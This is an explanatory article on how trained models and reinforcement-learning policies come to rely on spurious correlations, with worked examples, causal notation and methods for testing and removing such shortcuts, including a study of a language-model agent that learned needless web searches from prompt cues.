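# Spurious confounders in training environments: how learned policies come to rely on them, and causal methods for separating them out

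## What a confounder in a training environment is, and why learners follow it

Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" broadly, to mean a variable that accompanies the right answer during training without determining it. A system that follows this variable can score well in training, then fail in use when the variable no longer accompanies the right answer. In a standard example, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise cows well until it was shown cows away from grass. Robots and self-driving cars can fail in the same way, but their errors are wrong actions. Causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of changing something rather than only observing it, provides the language for describing the problem and many of the proposed solutions.

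### Policies, causes and interventions

An agent is a program that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds its policy by trial and error. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward function that scores each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A state describes the situation at one moment (for a car, this includes its speed, the light and the vehicles around it), and an agent often observes only part of it. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

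Some policies are learned from records instead. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions, and offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past decisions, without acting in the world. In every case, training is the period in which the policy still changes in response to data, and deployment is the period of use that follows. In reinforcement learning, "environment" means the world the agent acts in, but in work on invariance it means one setting that a batch of data comes from, such as one hospital.

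The basic object in causal methods is the structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a graph of which causes which, and a function that gives each variable from its direct causes and some noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. The barometer on the boiler normally tracks the pressure, so a reading x is good evidence about the pressure y. But breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero doesn't change the pressure, so p(y | do(x)) = p(y), which is not the same as p(y | x).

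### Two senses of "confounder"

Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even though neither causes the other, but the word is also used loosely for any misleading correlated variable. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) documents both usages and recommends keeping "confounder" for the common cause. The distinction matters in practice because the standard corrections for a common cause do not help with a shortcut that has none. In the barometer example, pressure causes the reading directly, with no third variable causing both, but a controller that relied on the reading would still fail if the needle stuck.

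"Spurious" also has several meanings. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few papers that used a causal definition in a first sample of 65. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious if it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was one a human would not use, or did social harm. These criteria can conflict with the statistical definition. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tide and brightness is non-causal, but it is stable, and a tide forecast based on it might do reasonably well. For a trained policy, it matters whether a correlation holds in deployment, so here a spurious correlation means an association in the training data that does not hold, or need not hold, in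 deployment because it does not reflect what determines the right output.

A causal variable determines the right action, label or reward. A nuisance variable correlates with the right output in training but does not determine it. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses the nuisance variable in place of the causal one.

Misleading correlations get into training in five ways:

- A hidden common cause moves two variables together, as the daily round of human life does with daylight and traffic.
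- An action leaves a by-product that later looks like its reason, as when a dashboard brake light comes on because the driver brakes and an imitator learns to brake because the light is on.
- The way people collected the data ties two things together: in a case that Geirhos and colleagues recount, a pneumonia detector learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the X-ray, and guessed from each hospital's rate of pneumonia.
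- The agent's own settled behaviour can do it, since an agent that keeps to certain trajectories may, as *Bad Habits* (2023) demonstrates, pick up correlations that fail once it leaves them.
- Designers happen to place features together, for example in a game whose goal always stands against the same wall.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) describes confounding that differs from the kind studied in earlier work on imitation learning, because the agent's own behaviour helps create the correlation that misleads it.

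### Daylight and traffic, worked through

The driving example comes from *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Traffic is heavy by day and sparse at night, but neither brightness nor traffic causes the other. They are linked through the sun and human activity, which the car does not observe. This hidden variable is best understood as the daily schedule that ties people's movements to the light, and it is a confounder in the strict sense.

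An example with invented numbers illustrates how a learner uses a confounder. Suppose traffic is heavy half the time, and the car should drive cautiously in heavy traffic and normally in light traffic. The car has two inputs, daylight and a traffic sensor. In training, daylight matches traffic 95% of the time (traffic is heavy when it is bright, or light when it is dark). The sensor is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of whether daylight matches traffic. In deployment, daylight is unrelated to traffic and matches it only half the time, while the sensor works as before.

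| Daylight matches traffic | Sensor is right | Share in training | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% | 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% |
| yes | no | 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% | 0.50 × 0.20 = 10% |
| no | yes | 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% | 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% |
| no | no | 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% | 0.50 × 0.20 = 10% |

When the two inputs agree, the best rule follows both. In training they disagree 23% of the time, and daylight is correct in 19 of those 23 points, or about 83% of the disagreements. The best rule therefore follows daylight in every case. The sensor can affect the car's confidence but never changes what the car does. Daylight alone scores 76 + 19 = 95% in training, and the sensor alone scores 76 + 4 = 80%.

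In deployment the daylight rule scores 40 + 10 = 50%, which is no better than chance, while the sensor rule still scores 40 + 40 = 80%. If the link had reversed instead of disappearing, with traffic mostly at night, the daylight rule would score below 50%.

The learning worked as it should. Kaddour and colleagues call a model's reliance on such associations "a feature, not a bug", since a model that ignored them without being instructed to would waste information. The daylight rule is the best one for the car's training environment, and it remains the better of the two as long as daylight matches traffic more than 80% of the time.

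### Why more data and held-out data do not help

The calculation above used the true training probabilities, which a learner would have only after infinitely many examples. More data from the same environment can only bring the learner closer to that answer. With 1,000 examples, the estimated accuracy of each rule would typically be off by about one percentage point, while the gap between the two rules is fifteen points. A million examples would make the learner even more likely to choose the daylight rule.

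The general picture is a little more complicated, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work it out. They treat learning as compression. A rule p costs some fixed number of bits L(p) to describe, plus a number of bits for every example it predicts imperfectly, so that over N examples the learner in effect minimises

L(p) + N × (excess bits per example under p).

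A learner adopts a simple rule when the number of training examples, N, is small, and switches to a more complicated rule once N exceeds the difference in their description lengths divided by the bits the complicated rule saves per example. More data therefore stops the learner from relying on a shortcut if the robust rule is the more complicated one and also predicts better in training. But more data does harm if the complicated rule exploits some intricate feature of the training settings, because the learner eventually picks that feature up. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits to which they added a misleading colour and a bank of watermark patterns. The dataset size at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. This close agreement comes from one semi-synthetic benchmark, and the theory assumes that the rules use entirely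 separate features.

Daylight is a bad case under this account because more data strengthens the learner's preference for it. Daylight is surely easier to extract from a camera image than the sensor reading, so it has an advantage from the start. Predicting traffic from daylight also leaves only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per example, compared with about 0.72 bits from the sensor, so each further example adds 0.43 bits to that advantage.

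Testing on held-out data misses the problem for a related reason. Engineers usually set aside a random part of the data and score the trained system on it. That part comes from the same environment, so daylight matches traffic 95% of the time there too, and an engineer who chose between the two rules by held-out score would choose daylight. Someone who already suspected the daylight rule could pick out the 5% of cases where daylight doesn't match traffic and see the rule fail on all of them. But an engineer who saw only the overall score would have no reason to look, and if daylight matched traffic perfectly in training, there would be no such cases to find.

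In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed treating many known failures as one problem, shortcut learning. Researchers had been studying these failures under separate names, such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading its questioners' faces. Geirhos and colleagues sorted decision rules by how well they generalize. Some rules fail even on the training data, and some fit the training data but fail on held-out data of the same kind. Shortcuts work on that held-out data but fail on data from a different distribution, while the intended rule works on all of these.

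Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance when the shapes were in other positions. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures, so nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues also warned that larger datasets would not eliminate shortcuts. This has held up for correlations like the one with daylight, but the compression results show that it is not always true.

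### Why networks learn the simpler feature first

In the daylight example, the shortcut is the more accurate rule in training, so any competent learner would find it. Neural networks also often use the simpler of two features even when the other predicts just as well or better, which makes the problem worse.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. In one experiment, they made each image by stacking two pictures. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a car and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles between images left performance intact, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. In a synthetic version, the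 networks still relied on the simple feature even when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the complex features were perfectly accurate.

How simple a feature is for a network to learn depends partly on how prominent it is in the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built data in which the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, then amplified the shortcut 64-fold. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. The comparison with the best classifier matters because some use of the weaker feature is statistically correct when the two are correlated. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer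 of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In images, making an object larger had a similar effect, which may partly explain why networks so often rely on background features, such as daylight that fills the whole frame, instead of the objects in the foreground.

The order in which a network learns features also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for an idealised network, that the spurious feature is learned faster at the start of training whenever βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ. Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature to be learned faster. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training as it happens, collects evidence of the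 same ordering elsewhere: networks learn differences in averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, then subtler patterns, and language models learn early which word tends to follow which. It also questions the usual explanation that networks favour simple patterns. They may instead favour whatever occurs most often, and simple patterns happen to occur often.

Neural networks do not always behave this way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicle half of the stacked digits and vehicles. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a newer optimiser, Muon, on digits with a telltale pixel added. Muon learned the two features more evenly, which helped when the pixel was bright.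 It hurt when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and gradient descent favoured it. The harm from preferring simple features therefore depends on which feature is simplest.

### Why acting in the environment is not enough

A reinforcement learning agent intervenes on its environment when it tries different actions, and interventions separate causes from things that merely correlate with them. Reinforcement learning might therefore seem to avoid the problem of confounding. Kaddour and colleagues ask whether it is already "causal", and their short answer is yes.

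For one kind of confounding the protection is real. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give aggressive treatment to the patients they sense are gravely ill. Those patients do badly whatever the treatment, so the records make a useful treatment look harmful. With u for the hidden condition, s for what the records show and a for the treatment, the records yield

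E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a),

while the effect of actually giving the treatment is

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s).

The two differ only in the last factor. An agent that chose treatments itself, without access to u, would break the link between u and a and measure the right quantity, whereas one that learned offline from the doctors' log would measure the wrong quantity because the link would remain in its data.

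An agent that learns by trial and error controls only its own actions. If a car tries both cautious and normal driving thousands of times on bright days when its sensor reports light traffic, it finds that caution is right about 83% of the time. That is a correct, unconfounded estimate of what caution achieves in this environment, but it still teaches the car to drive cautiously whenever it is bright. Trying different actions doesn't change the correlation between daylight and traffic, because both are part of the state and a hidden schedule sets them together. Ding and colleagues formalise this as a state-confounded decision process.

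The intervention do(daylight = bright), carried out at hours chosen independently of traffic, would expose the shortcut. Under that intervention, a sensor report of light traffic would be right 80% of the time, so caution would help in only 20% of those cases. The car cannot control daylight, but an engineer can do so in a simulator.

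## Testing whether a trained policy relies on a nuisance variable

An engineer with a driving simulator can switch a scene from day to night, keep the traffic the same, and see whether the car drives differently. Most tests for shortcuts extend this experiment. The tester lists variables that might mislead the policy, builds pairs of inputs that differ in only one of them, and measures how often the policy's decision changes within a pair. The tester then compares the policy's performance on its worst group of cases with its average performance. These tests require control over the policy's inputs but no access to its inner workings.

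### Choosing what to change

The best way to find candidate nuisance variables is to know how the data was produced. For example, someone who knows that traffic follows the daily schedule, or that one hospital puts a metal token on its X-rays, has a variable to test.

Researchers also look for candidate variables with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a policy's output. These maps can suggest variables but are poor evidence that a policy relies on them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They also ran experiments on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. The agent collected less reward when they replaced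 the score with random numbers or reset it to zero every few moves, so the policy did depend on the display. But the maps looked much the same for every alteration to the score, so they could not be used to predict which changes would reduce reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's, and trained agents use it. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play. The shortcut becomes visible only when the game changes. Blüml and colleagues edited the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, and agents that had mastered the ordinary game then played worse.

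The ordinary and edited games are close to a counterfactual pair, meaning two test inputs that differ only in one nuisance variable. A tester can make such a pair for a language model by adding or removing a phrase, and for a robot by moving the camera. Recorded driving data need more judgement. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested models that predict a self-driving car's path. Five people labelled each scene, and the researchers deleted every road user that none of the five thought had influenced the car, which left only 13% on average. Since the deleted road users had not affected the car, its recorded path was still the right answer.

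An agent's lower score after a change to its environment might only mean that the task has become harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore used variations that should make Atari games no harder, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars have stopped, and had people play 15 of them as a control. They improved on 13 of the 15, while IMPALA, the deep reinforcement learning agent that held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10. As a different control, Witty, Lee and colleagues trained benchmark agents directly on each altered condition to get an idea of what score is possible there (*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

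### Measuring decisions, then groups

The cue effect measures how far a nuisance variable changes a decision. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, define it for an agent's choice of tool, it is

cue effect = P(decision | input with the cue) − P(decision | same input without the cue),

averaged over the test inputs. In the driving example, a tester would hold the traffic sensor's report fixed and switch from dark to bright. A car that follows daylight would go from never driving cautiously to always doing so, which is a cue effect of 100 points. For a car that follows the sensor, the cue effect would be zero.

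Averages can hide such changes, as Roelofs and colleagues found. After the deletions, the average error of one of their models, MultiPath++, rose only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the average absolute change per scene was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original average error. The error changed little in most scenes but a great deal in a minority, sometimes by more than a metre. Predictions improved in 43% of scenes, and these gains cancelled most of the losses. A cue effect can hide changes in the same way if the cue pushes some decisions one way and some the other, so the absolute change within each pair is worth recording too.

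The worst-group gap compares groups of cases instead of pairs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for every combination of the right output and the nuisance variable. With R(g) for the error rate in group g, the gap is

worst-group gap = max R(g) − average error rate.

The driving example has four groups: heavy or light traffic in a bright or dark scene. The daylight rule is wrong in 5% of all training cases but in 100% of those that break the usual pairing of daylight and traffic, so the gap between its average and worst-group error is 95 points. The sensor rule has no gap because it is wrong 20% of the time in every group, although its average error is higher.

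Sagawa and colleagues, who also trained networks to do well on the worst group, measured large gaps in ordinary ones:

| Task | Nuisance variable | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

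These networks had at least 99.9% training accuracy even on their worst groups, so the gap appeared only on held-out data.

A performance gap between groups does not prove that a network uses the nuisance variable, because a group can also do badly if it is small or difficult. For example, only 56 of the 4,795 bird pictures used for training showed a waterbird on land. Testers also can't calculate the gap if the nuisance variable always matches the correct output in the available data. Counterfactual pairs avoid both problems, if testers can make them.

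### An agent that searched the web for the wrong reason

Yang and colleagues applied the pair test to a language-model agent that could search the web or run Python code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which typically need a search, and 500 mathematics questions, which typically need code. Each run was 30 steps of reinforcement learning with a single random seed. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

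Each run attached one cue to all the training questions of one kind and to none of the other kind. None of the cues made a tool more necessary, but three suggested searching: a label that looked like a web-index entry, a reference tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The other three suggested code: a notebook cell header, the opening line of a Python script, and a code tag.

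Yang and colleagues trained the agents with the search cues on factual questions, then tested them on mathematics questions with and without the cues. The mathematics questions came from DeepMath, which was also used in training, and from GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems that was not.

| Cue | Test set | Search rate with / without cue | Cue effect (points) | Accuracy with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
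| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 53.4% / 54.0% |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 48.8% / 57.4% |
| Answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 | 81.6% / 93.4% |

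Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in agents trained without cues, so the habit came from training.

Final accuracy was an unreliable sign of the fault. The web-index label produced the largest rise in needless searches, 39.2 points on GSM8K, but accuracy there was only 1.4 points lower with the label. The accuracies come in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 questions per test set, few enough that a 1.4-point difference could easily be chance. The answer-tag instruction raised searches on GSM8K by only 9.5 points, but accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Needless searches probably don't explain all of that fall, since it is larger than the share of questions on which the agent searched. On DeepMath, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 5.2 points in an agent trained without it. Someone who checked only accuracy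 would probably have missed the effect of the web-index label, though they might have noticed that of the answer-tag instruction.

The reason is that an agent's chance of a correct answer depends on its choice of tool T only through

P(correct | x) = Σ_T π(T | x) P(correct | x, T),

where π(T | x) is the probability that the agent picks tool T for question x. If the agent does a needless search, ignores the result and is still as likely to be right, more searching leaves the sum unchanged. A reward for correct answers then gives training no reason to remove the habit.

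The code cues had almost no such effect. Agents trained with them on mathematics and then tested on factual questions ran Python at most 5.2 points more often with the cue than without it. Even that difference overstates how much the agents learned to rely on the cue, because the same cue raised Python use by 4.1 points in an agent that had never trained with it.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The agent had learned a useful habit of searching, which a cue could trigger, but had learned no such habit of running code. The code cues might also have been weaker, so Yang and colleagues swapped the two sets. Code cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues attached to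 the mathematics questions raised needless use of Python by at most 2.2 points. The large effect therefore appeared only when the agent had learned the task and the cue suited the tool. The evidence that competence matters is weaker than the evidence that the cue must suit the tool, because the task the agent learned and the one it didn't also differ in subject and tool. A run in which the agent mastered the mathematics would help settle whether competence matters.

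The cue effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. Yang and colleagues varied how often the answer-tag instruction accompanied questions that called for a search. At 80%, the cue effect on DeepMath was 11.7 points. At 70% it was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was no more than about two points. This suggests a threshold between 70% and 80%, although the evidence comes from one cue and one seed per run.

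To remove the shortcut, they penalised the decision itself. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary for the question, and the agent lost 0.5 for each call that was not:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls).

Two needless searches thus cancel the reward for a correct answer. With this penalty, the cue effect fell to 0.3 points or less for all three search cues. When the cue was present, accuracy on GSM8K was about 92% with the penalty and 82–86% without it. Designers can use the penalty without knowing which cue is misleading the agent, but they need a judge that can recognise an unnecessary call. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on mathematics, where the agents almost stopped searching, so it is unclear whether it also discouraged useful searches on factual questions.

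Reinforcement learning does not always strengthen shortcuts. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) compares a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems with its accuracy on a variant used to gauge reliance on spurious features. The relative difference in accuracy fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The direction of the change presumably depends on whether the training questions contain a cue that predicts the rewarded choice.

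### Testing critical states before deployment

A policy that acts over many steps passes through far too many states for anyone to test them all. It may also be right to use a variable in one state and wrong to use it in another. Arm pain should affect how a hospital treats an arm injury, for instance, but not how it treats a patient who is known to be having a heart attack. ReCCoVER, a method that Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, developed for reinforcement learning, deals with both difficulties by testing variables separately in a few critical states. It works as follows:

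1. Find the critical states. These are the states s for which V(s) > V(s′) for every state s′ that the agent can reach in one step, where V is the total reward that the policy can expect from a state. They tend to come just before a reward.
2. Train a second network while hiding different inputs in different episodes, so that it learns a separate policy for each chosen subset of the inputs.
3. In each critical state, apply an intervention do(f = v) to one variable f, and keep the altered state if it is rare in the policy's experience. Gajcin and Dusparic score rarity as 1/√n for a state that the policy has visited n times, and require a score above 0.9, which admits only states with at most one visit.
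4. Run the original policy and the restricted policies from each altered state for a few steps. If the original fails and a restricted policy does much better, flag the state.

The restricted policies act as a control. If an alteration makes the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach, all the policies fail and the method flags nothing.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on a taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that correlated with the destination, and trained a policy that relied on the description. The method found 16 critical states, generated an average of 8.81 altered environments for each, and flagged four states. In all four, the taxi was at the destination and about to drop the passenger off. The method flagged no states at the pick-up point, where the destination does not yet matter.

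In a second task, a car had to obey a traffic light while driving behind another vehicle, and the policy had learned to copy that vehicle instead of responding to the light. ReCCoVER found two critical states, generated 14 altered environments for each, and flagged one state, in which the policy followed the vehicle ahead through a red light. Gajcin and Dusparic then retrained the policies from both tasks to rely on better inputs in the flagged situations, and ReCCoVER flagged neither new policy.

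This is a modest test, because Gajcin and Dusparic created both faults deliberately. They randomised the destination in one task and the traffic light in the other, so that the policy had to rely on the misleading variable. They also chose which subsets of inputs to compare, four for the taxi and three for the traffic task. A set of n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 32 for the taxi's five inputs but more than a million for 20. The rule for critical states could also miss important cases, because it mostly selects moments when a reward is near, and a dangerous moment may not be near a reward.

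### Variables nobody listed

Pair tests find only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short programs, such as a check for the word "never". A statistical screen keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and the change in the classifier's output indicates whether it relied on the pattern.

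On a standard task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the screen. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, but RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on only six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a particular label by about ten, yet neither model relied on it. Correlations in the data are therefore only candidates for what a model relies on. The automatic list was also incomplete. In a dataset of online comments with labels for eight demographic identities, the method recovered six but missed "male" and "female". It also cannot find shortcuts that are hard for a short program to detect, such as topic or style.

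Another approach starts from the model's decision instead of a list of suspected variables. A counterfactual explanation is a small, meaningful change to an input that flips the model's output, which a person can then inspect. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses these explanations to look for shortcuts in image classifiers without knowing their number or complexity in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example with photographs of faces. One explanation flipped the decision by making the person smile, which was the intended feature, while another left the mouth unchanged and made a watermark more opaque. A person still has to recognise that the watermark is irrelevant, and the search can reveal only changes that the image generator can make.

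### Altered inputs that are unnatural

Altering the input can change a policy's behavior even if the policy doesn't rely on the nuisance variable. Blurring part of a game's image, for example, changes the pixels without changing the state of the game, and may produce an image the game could never display. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion, and a policy that fails on it may only be reacting to a strange input. They call an intervention "fat-hand" if it changes something relevant besides its target. Moving the player to a new position can do this, and a different decision may then be correct. They recommend changing the state of the game in ways that preserve the concept being tested, for example by reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry.

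In the driving results, part of the models' sensitivity to irrelevant road users may be unfamiliarity with empty roads. Deleting every irrelevant road user removed 87% of all road users on average, and scenes that empty may have been rare in training. This deletion changed the error by an average of 0.131 metres across all the models, but the change was only 0.051 metres when Roelofs and colleagues deleted the same number of irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones. Deleting the relevant ones changed it by 0.145 metres, so the models clearly distinguished the two kinds to some extent. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023), which revisits the benchmark, likewise found existing models partly resilient to the removal of irrelevant road users.

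The Atari results are ambiguous in the same way. A road full of stationary cars is easy for a person, but the agent never saw one in training, so its failure there may not come from a shortcut. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in Pong, where the position of the opponent's paddle is known to correlate with that of the ball.

Rewriting a text to remove one feature often changes others. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right label, but they acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of language models that act as judges, proves a bound on how far these unintended changes can distort an estimate of which features are nuisances. *RATE* (2024) offers a practical correction. If a rewrite changed only its target, reversing the change with a second rewrite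 should restore the original scores, so any remaining difference reveals the side effects of rewriting. The method then compares the rewritten text with the twice-rewritten text instead of the original, so that both carry side effects. These effects cancel only to the extent that the two rewrites introduce similar changes.

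## Reinforcement learning: correlations made by the agent's own behaviour or by the design of its levels

When a test shows that a reinforcement learning agent relies on a nuisance variable, the remedy depends on where the correlation came from. If the agent produced the correlation by settling into a routine, the agent needs more varied experience or a different training signal. If the designers built it into the levels (the separate mazes, maps or game stages on which the agent trains), they need to change the levels.

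### How a routine creates a correlation

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek use the term "policy confounding" for correlations that an agent's own policy produces. Their main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the starting cell, then must walk to the far end and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong goal and −0.1 for every step, so a direct route is best. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, although it can remember past observations.

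The habit forms in stages:

1. Early in training the agent wanders, and it can reach any cell after either signal. Its location reveals nothing about the signal, so it has to remember the signal to choose a goal.
2. It then finds a short route to each goal. After a green signal it moves up and follows the upper path, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows the lower path.
3. Once it keeps to these two paths, it is on the upper path only when the signal was green. Location now predicts the correct goal perfectly.
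4. Remembering the signal after the first move no longer improves its reward, and the network stops using it.

The test version of the maze has ice in the middle, which slides the agent between the upper and lower paths. An agent that chooses its goal by location then heads for the wrong one. During training, its score on the icy maze rose at first, then fell once it had committed to its two paths. The cells beyond the ice are not new, since the agent could have crossed between the paths in the original maze and probably did so early in training. Suau and his co-authors therefore call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, meaning that the agent fails on unusual routes through a familiar environment.

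They confirmed the explanation with counterfactual pairs, switching the remembered signal from green to purple at each cell and measuring how much the agent's action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps it had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, where the agent needs the signal to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start of the maze. The agent had therefore learned to use the signal and then lost the skill, so a copy of the policy saved earlier in training may be more robust than the final one.

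The signal is a confounder in the strict sense, because it determines both which path the agent takes and which goal gives a reward. But it affects the path only through the policy. If the agent moved at random, the signal would not influence its location, and the correlation would disappear.

### Sufficient everywhere, or only under the current policy

The theory turns on what information a policy needs to keep. A representation Φ(s) keeps some of the variables in state s and drops the rest. It is sufficient everywhere (the technical term is Markov) if, for every state s and action a,

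R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a),

and if Φ(s) and a also predict the next representation as well as s and a do. A representation is sufficient only under the current policy π (π-Markov) if these conditions hold for the states that π visits and the actions that π takes, but not necessarily for others. In the T-Maze, the signal and the location together are sufficient everywhere. After the first move, location alone is sufficient under the policy that keeps to two paths.

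A policy confounds a representation when, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or when the same inequality holds for the prediction of the next representation. Here do(Φ(s)) covers every state that shares the kept variables' values, including states the policy never visits. An agent that follows its two paths always earns +1 at the green goal. Under do(location = green goal), the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

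A representation that is sufficient only under the current policy can also contain variables that are useless in general. If an agent always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, it can work out its position from a step counter and act without observing its surroundings. Suau and co-authors think this explains several earlier findings, such as agents that relied on a game's timer or on background clouds, and agents that scored highly on Atari games by memorising sequences of actions.

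They also built two other small environments, Key2Door and Diversion. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In training it always starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it nears the door. It fails when it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent sees both its row and its column, but its usual route stays in the top row. It learns to ignore the row and fails when a diversion forces it into the bottom one. The agent in Diversion can see everything it needs at every step, so the problem isn't limited to tasks that require memory.

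### Keeping old and unusual experience in the training data

The simplest remedies widen the range of routes in the training data. Suau and his co-authors compared two standard algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's recent experience, and a deep Q-network (DQN), which also learns from a replay buffer of experience from earlier policies. In all three environments, PPO's score on the altered version fell as the agent settled into its routine. DQN stayed optimal on the original and altered versions.

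DQN kept its performance in the icy maze when its replay buffer had room for 100,000 experiences, but lost it when the buffer had room for only 10,000, because recent and very similar routes filled the buffer. The small buffer worked if the agent continued to take a random action 10% of the time. Similarly, PPO kept its performance in the icy maze when the researchers replaced 20% of its actions with random ones.

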